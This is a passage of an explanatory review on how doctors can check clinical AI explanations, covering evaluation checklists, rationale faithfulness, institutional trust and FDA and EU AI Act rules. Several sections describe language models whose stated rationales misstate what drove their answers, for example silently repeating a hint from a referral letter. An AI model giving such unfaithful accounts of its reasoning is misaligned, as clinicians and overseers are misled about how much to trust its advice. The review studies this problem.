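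Another approach splits an answer into individual claims and checks each one against guidelines, as in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*. That paper cites a randomized study in which clinicians trusted recommendations presented this way substantially more than those with traditional explanations, though higher trust is an improvement only if clinicians still reject the wrong recommendations.

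Checking sources works best for general medical claims. Clinicians can confirm in a guideline that trimethoprim raises creatinine, but they need the patient's record to check that a particular patient took it, and they may need further tests to show that it caused the rise. A correct citation also doesn't show where the model got the claim. Van Dort and Heuss (2026) found that a model's decision to attach a citation is separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage.

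### Is a correct but unfaithful rationale good enough?

Every sentence of a rationale can be true of the patient and the disease even if the model reached its diagnosis in another way. Arguably, this doesn't matter to the doctor. A mathematical proof is valid however its author found it, and a doctor who has confirmed the findings and agrees that they establish the diagnosis has good reason to believe it. Xu and colleagues' account is compatible with this view. They call reasoning decorative if it doesn't drive the answer and unfaithful only if it also misdescribes what did, and they note that decorative reasoning can still help a reader check the answer.

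This defence holds only if the argument would convince the doctor without the model's authority. Many rationales don't meet that condition. In the X-ray experiment by Kayser and colleagues, for example, mostly correct text made wrong diagnoses more persuasive.

A rationale is also poor evidence that an answer is right if the model can write an equally convincing one for a wrong answer. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and a doctor finds its rationale convincing for 90% of right answers and 85% of wrong ones. A convincing rationale raises the probability that the answer is right only from 80% to 81%. If the doctor were convinced by just 30% of the rationales for wrong answers, the probability would rise to 92%. Doctors could get a rough sense of this by asking the model to argue for the next most likely diagnosis and seeing whether that argument is less convincing.

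Omissions in an unfaithful rationale can matter even for a single patient. For example, a referral letter might wrongly suggest pneumonia, and a model might follow that suggestion as readily as the tested models followed hints. If the model's rationale cites only the cough and fever, the doctor may mistake its answer for an independent second opinion when it only repeats the letter.

A correct but unfaithful rationale can be good enough for a doctor who wants reasons to check and will base the decision on them. But the doctor would need more than that to judge how much weight to give the model's opinion, or whether the model will recognize the same disease in a patient who lacks the usual signs.

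### Reading a model's internal activity as text

Researchers are also trying to find out what a model used without relying on its rationale. This is increasingly necessary because newer models solve more hard problems without visible reasoning. In December 2025, Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, presented work on training language models to answer questions about their own internal activity in ordinary language. A model writes these answers too, so they also need to be tested for faithfulness.

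## Who can check what: checklists, rules and the division of labour

A doctor can look up the medical claims in a model's rationale but cannot see whether the model used them. Several groups have therefore published guidelines or checklists for assessing explanations of clinical AI. These documents differ in which kinds of correctness they cover and in what order.

### What the guidelines and checklists cover

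*Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2022) sets out five criteria, drawn up after a study with 30 neurosurgeons. Clinicians should be able to understand an explanation without technical training, use it in their reasoning and receive it quickly. The explanation should also be truthful, the paper's term for faithful to the model, and its plausibility should be informative, meaning that it looks reasonable when the model is right and unreasonable when the model is wrong.

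They put truthfulness before plausibility for two reasons. If a map misrepresents the model and looks absurd, a doctor may reject correct advice. And if developers choose a method only because its maps look plausible, those maps can make wrong advice look reasonable.

The group applied the criteria to 16 heatmap methods, using networks that read brain and knee MRI scans. In a deletion test on the brain scans, five methods beat random maps by about 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. That success did not carry over to the knee scans, where every method scored about 0. As in the group's earlier experiment, plausibility scores for right and wrong predictions overlapped too much to help a doctor spot errors. Some methods were also slow, and one way of estimating Shapley values took about 37 minutes per brain scan. Jin and colleagues concluded that none of the 16 was fit for clinical use.

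*Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2025) offers 14 items for people who develop, report or review explanations. Clinicians use four-point scales to rate an explanation's relevance to the clinical task, its support for a decision (actionability), and its agreement with background knowledge, expert beliefs and clinical consensus (coherence). Separate items cover correctness against a ground truth, consistency, and whether the method captures causes. No item specifically tests whether the explanation describes the model.

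Brankovic and colleagues recommend that clinicians' dashboards show only highly relevant, actionable variables, which could make explanations less faithful. They would make length of stay optional, for example, because a long stay predicts deterioration but gives doctors nothing to act on. If length of stay accounted for most of a patient's score, a list without it would misstate the reason for the alert. They also warn that heavy reliance on length of stay can indicate a biased model, but a clinician could not notice that reliance if the dashboard hid the variable.

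The framework by Lago and colleagues tests explanations for consistency, then plausibility, then fidelity, and finally usefulness. Consistency means that small changes to an image should not greatly change its explanation. The order is meant to save clinicians' time by removing poor methods before the study of usefulness. But researchers can test both plausibility and fidelity on existing data, so testing fidelity first would save clinicians just as much time. The framework sets no pass marks, and it represents the views of Lago and colleagues, not FDA policy.

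Their demonstration shows why the details of a test matter. They removed the most highlighted part of a synthetic mammogram and ran the model again. In one example, the prediction stayed the same but the heatmap changed substantially, which they took as a sign of higher fidelity. In an ordinary deletion test, an unchanged prediction would be evidence against the heatmap's fidelity.

Innani and colleagues organize their recommendations for pathology around five questions: where the model focused, how much each feature contributed, whether a region influenced the output, which clinical concepts explain the decision, and what would change the prediction. They use "causal validity" for evidence that a highlighted region influences the model's output. In CLIX-M, the same term refers to causal relations between a patient's features and the outcome. A developer who reports causal validity could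 therefore mean either that the side marker changes the score or that smoking causes the disease.

| Instrument | Faithfulness | Scientific correctness | Plausibility | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Tested before plausibility | No separate test | Tested as a sign of the model's errors | Understandability, relevance and speed |
| Brankovic and colleagues | No specific item | Partly, through correctness and causal validity | Coherence scale | Relevance and actionability scales |
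| Lago and colleagues | Tested after plausibility | Treated as part of plausibility | Tested after consistency | Study with clinicians |
| Innani and colleagues | Tested by altering the image | Judged by agreement with established pathology | Expert agreement | Method chosen to suit the question |

None of the four includes a new experiment on the patient's tissue as a standard test.

### Rewarding explanations for being familiar

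A coherence score can favour an explanation method that hides a model's faults. Suppose a pneumonia network relies on the lungs in 80 patients and is right for 72 of them, and relies on a side marker in another 20 and is right for 10. One explanation method always highlights the lungs, while another highlights whatever the network used. Radiologists give every map of the lungs 4 points for coherence and every map of the marker 1 point.

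| | Method that always highlights the lungs | Method that highlights what the network used |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating, all patients | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| Average rating, right predictions | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Average rating, wrong predictions | 4.0 | 2.3 |

A developer who picks the method with the higher average rating will pick the one that conceals the marker. Comparing the ratings for right and wrong predictions, as Jin and colleagues propose, favours the faithful method, because only its ratings fall when the network is wrong. Both comparisons use the same ratings, so the problem is treating a high average as the goal.

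Scoring agreement is still worthwhile because most explanations that contradict established medicine are probably wrong, and a low score can help a developer find a fault. Brankovic and colleagues also say that the sum of the three clinical scales would not be meaningful, so a high coherence score need not make up for a low score on another scale. But for images, they suggest measuring correctness by overlap with known relevant regions. If experts drew those regions, the correctness item again rewards agreement with experts.

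The score also depends on who gives it. When Jin and colleagues had neurosurgeons rate heatmaps, their agreement was no better than chance by one measure (a kappa of 0.009) and 0.528 by another, below the usual minimum of 0.667. Brankovic and colleagues recommend using several experts. This makes the average score more stable but does not correct a mistaken belief that all the experts share.

### Who can do which check

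When an AI's explanation cites a finding, a clinician at the bedside can check the record or examine the patient to see whether the finding is present, and use medical knowledge to judge whether it is relevant to the decision. To test whether the advice would change without the finding, the clinician needs software that allows them to change an input and run the case again. Even if the advice stays the same, the finding may have influenced the original advice, because other inputs can carry the same information.

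A hospital can find patterns that no single clinician sees by testing the system on local patients and continuing to audit the system's errors. Brankovic and colleagues suggest comparing the main factors behind correct and incorrect predictions. For example, if the PORTABLE label were a leading factor in 40% of false alarms but only 5% of correct alerts, staff would know to investigate it. Small audits can miss problems, though. If staff check 60 explanations and find no invented findings, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%.

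Developers are best placed to test faithfulness, because they can scramble the model's parameters or retrain it with a planted shortcut. Innani and colleagues want them to report at least one method based on the network's internal calculations and one based on altering the input, and to describe any disagreement. Researchers who alter a slide should blur a region or fill it with neighbouring tissue instead of blacking it out. A hospital could run tests that alter the input on a vendor's closed system, because they require only inputs and outputs. But some of these tests need thousands of runs per slide, so the vendor would have to cooperate.

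A laboratory can test what an explanation claims about the patient by making a new measurement, but it cannot tell from the tissue alone whether the model relied on what the explanation describes.

*Closing the Trust Gap in Medical Imaging AI*, a summary of a 2026 framework by Savage and colleagues, likewise assigns distinct responsibilities to developers, vendors and healthcare institutions. Technical robustness comes first, because a persuasive explanation that fails basic tests can make a system less safe.

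### From an alert to a decision

Bodlović, Lewiński and colleagues (2024), in *Explanatory Dialogues and Digital Medicine*, take a case from a collection based on Spanish medical exams. A 32-year-old woman with cerebral palsy comes to the emergency department with dark urine, a high fever and a dry cough. Blood tests show a raised white cell count and many spherocytes (abnormally round red cells), but no blasts (the immature cells typical of acute leukaemia). Her blood also contains a panagglutinin, an antibody that reacts with nearly all red cells.

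In their imagined exchange, an AI system suggests autoimmune haemolytic anaemia (immune destruction of red blood cells) associated with a respiratory infection. The doctor asks why it is not acute leukaemia, which could also cause dark urine, fever and a cough. The system answers that leukaemia would not explain the antibody or the absence of blasts.

Suppose this answer appears beside an alert in a hospital. Doctors usually treat this anaemia with steroids, which can temporarily suppress some leukaemias and make them harder to diagnose. The doctor therefore has good reason to check for leukaemia before starting treatment, if the patient's condition allows.

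| Question | Who can answer it, and how | The doctor's position |
|---|---|---|
| Are the cited findings present? | The doctor, from the blood film and the blood bank's report | Can check |
| Do they favour anaemia over leukaemia? | The doctor, from medical knowledge | Can check |
| Are antibodies attached to her red cells? | The laboratory, with a direct antiglobulin test | Can check when the result arrives |
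| Does the answer omit a finding that points elsewhere? | The doctor, by reading the whole record | Can partly check |
| Did the system rely on the findings it cites? | The developer, by removing them alone and in combination | Must take on trust |
| How often is the system right about such patients? | The hospital and the developer, from validation data | Must take on trust |

Checking the findings gives the doctor evidence about the diagnosis as well as a way to confirm the system's answer. The absence of blasts in the blood makes leukaemia less likely but does not rule it out, because some patients with acute leukaemia have none there. The antibody is stronger evidence for the anaemia. If the antiglobulin test is positive and nothing else suggests leukaemia, the doctor can decide on steroids mainly from evidence that does not depend on the system.

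The system's reliability is much harder to establish. About one to three people in 100,000 develop this anaemia each year, so a hospital serving 500,000 people might see 5 to 15 new cases a year. Collecting the roughly 140 cases needed to estimate the detection rate reasonably precisely would take 9 to 28 years, so the hospital would have to rely on results from elsewhere.

The doctor also cannot tell whether a language model reached its answer independently or only followed an earlier note in the record that said "probable haemolysis".

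### Trust in the institution

The philosophers Mark Theunissen and Jacob Browning think doctors most need an account of why they should rely on the system at all. *Putting explainable AI in context* (2022) calls this an institutional explanation. It covers what the designers wanted the system to do, how clinicians shaped it, which patients it suits, how it performed in practice and when someone will test it again.

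Theunissen and Browning argue that an accuracy score or a heatmap means little to a doctor who has no reason to trust the people who built the system. They compare this to surgical consent, an example they borrow from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Patients agree to surgery because they already trust the surgeon's training, certification and professional oversight, not because the consent form explains the risks well.

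A friend of one of them had finished chemotherapy when an AI system predicted that another round would make her cancer less likely to return. Her doctors pressed her to have the extra round but could not tell her how developers had trained the system, which cancers it was most reliable for or when anyone had last evaluated it. A list of the features behind her score would not have answered those questions. She also had to weigh the benefit against how miserable the treatment made her.

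An institutional explanation also has to be kept up to date. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many hospitals used an algorithm from the software company Epic to predict which patients would deteriorate, although nobody had tested it independently. Theunissen and Browning think this was defensible at first, because the alternatives were also uncertain. They think it was no longer justified to keep using the algorithm without independent testing eight months later, by which time the virus, the patients and doctors' knowledge had all changed.

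They also apply their account to the model that predicted fewer pneumonia deaths among patients with asthma. A list of important features would have put asthma near the top but left out the intensive care that lowered these patients' death rate. Doctors needed to know that the predictions depended on each patient receiving the usual care for someone with their history.

This is right about what doctors needed, but somebody first had to discover the problem, in this case from a set of readable rules. An institution can warn doctors only about problems it has found, so institutional explanations depend on faithful explanations of the model, even if only developers and auditors see those model explanations. Institutional explanations also depend on independent checks, since a vendor has a financial interest in sounding trustworthy.

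### Explanations as a source of doubt

Bodlović and colleagues ask what a doctor wants when questioning an AI system. The answer is mainly a justified diagnosis, and ultimately a true one. Understanding, in their sense, includes being able to say what would follow if the case were different. But a doctor treating a woman seldom needs to know what the system would say about a 62-year-old man, unless that helps assess the evidence about her.

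They argue that understanding is too permissive a goal, partly because a system can have it despite evidence that ought to count against its conclusion. Suppose the system ignored the woman's raised white cell count, which might wrongly have pointed to leukaemia, and this helped it reach the right answer. On one philosophical account, the system could still understand why she has anaemia. But its diagnosis would not be justified, because it left out relevant evidence.

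One can develop this into the modest view that an explanation is valuable mainly because it can reveal a reason for doubt, though Bodlović and colleagues do not go that far. A doctor can notice that the network ignored the white cell count or relied on a side marker without understanding the whole network. A sensible explanation is much weaker evidence that the answer is right, because a system can also produce one for a wrong answer.

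This view sets a lower standard than requiring explanations to convey understanding, but explanations must still be faithful. An unfaithful explanation can hide a side marker the model relies on, leaving clinicians with no reason for doubt, or highlight a hospital tag the model ignores, giving them a false one. Clinicians also have to recognize the warning when an explanation provides it. In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, heatmaps of deliberately biased models did not significantly reduce the harm those models caused.

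Bodlović and colleagues raise the complication of a system that is right about this woman, for good medical reasons, but would be wrong about any other set of symptoms. They suggest that her doctor might not care, since the diagnosis is accurate and holds up under questioning. But a doctor who does not yet know the diagnosis cannot tell that her case is the one the system gets right. A record of failures with other patients is a good reason to order the antiglobulin test before relying on the system, and the hospital is more likely than the doctor to have that record.

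Doubts are also more useful when they reach someone who can investigate them. Innani and colleagues use "contestability" for the ability to inspect, challenge and override an output. In their example, a pathologist overrides a suggested cancer grade, records the disagreement in the report and triggers a review. A hospital that collects such disagreements can check whether they share a cause.

### Legal requirements

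Under US law, decision support software is not regulated as a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or certain signals, such as heart tracings. It must work with medical information, and it must support a professional's decision rather than replace it. The professional must also be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the recommendation. The FDA interprets these conditions in its January 2026 guidance, but its interpretation is not binding.

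Because of the condition on images, software that reads X-rays or tissue slides remains a device however well it explains its output. The system in the anaemia case might qualify for the exemption if it used symptoms and laboratory results and left the diagnosis to the doctor, but not if it analysed a photograph of the blood film. Urgency also matters. The FDA lists software that predicts future cardiovascular events from a few familiar measurements as an example of what it does not intend to regulate, but it would still oversee the same software if the prediction were for an event within 24 hours. According to the National Law Review, the FDA also considers urgency and the level of automation when it decides whether a professional can review the basis of the advice.

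The law firm Frier Levitt reports that, for that review, the FDA recommends stating the intended use, the patient population, the required inputs and, in plain language, how developers built and validated the algorithm. Another article in the National Law Review also lists relevant information about the individual patient, including what is known and unknown. Much of this resembles an institutional explanation, and none of it requires testing whether the stated reasons caused the output.

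The FDA expects the medical information behind such software to be accurate and supported by evidence. For example, it still oversees software that uses genetic variants without established relevance to the recommendation. This favours familiar medical knowledge but does not ban new findings, since a developer can seek authorization for the software as a device.

The European Union's AI Act sets broader duties for high-risk systems, a category that includes much medical AI. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for the people and organizations that use them to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Their instructions must be correct and state the system's accuracy and, where applicable, what information it can provide to explain its output. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to interpret its output correctly and be aware of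 automation bias.

The Act is in force, but these duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act itself, such as emergency triage. For AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, including medical devices, they apply from August 2, 2028.

Freyer and colleagues (2024) read the Act as requiring medical decision support to be explainable, either by design or through post-hoc methods. But Article 13 does not name a method, and a developer might argue that good documentation is enough for users to interpret an output. Article 86 gives some people affected by a decision a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only to uses on the Act's own list, which includes emergency triage but not most diagnostic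 devices.

Neither the US exemption nor the AI Act expressly requires the explanation of an individual output to be faithful to the model or correct about the disease. The AI Act comes closer because it requires instructions to be correct, including any on how to interpret a heatmap. But that duty concerns the system in general, so a heatmap could still be wrong about a particular patient.

Innani and colleagues say that regulators have not specified what evidence about explanations is sufficient, and propose that the requirement depend on risk. A picture of what the model focused on might be enough for sorting slides before a pathologist reads them. For moderate risks, developers would also have to report measures of faithfulness. For high risks, they would have to use several methods and show that the explanations hold up across hospitals.
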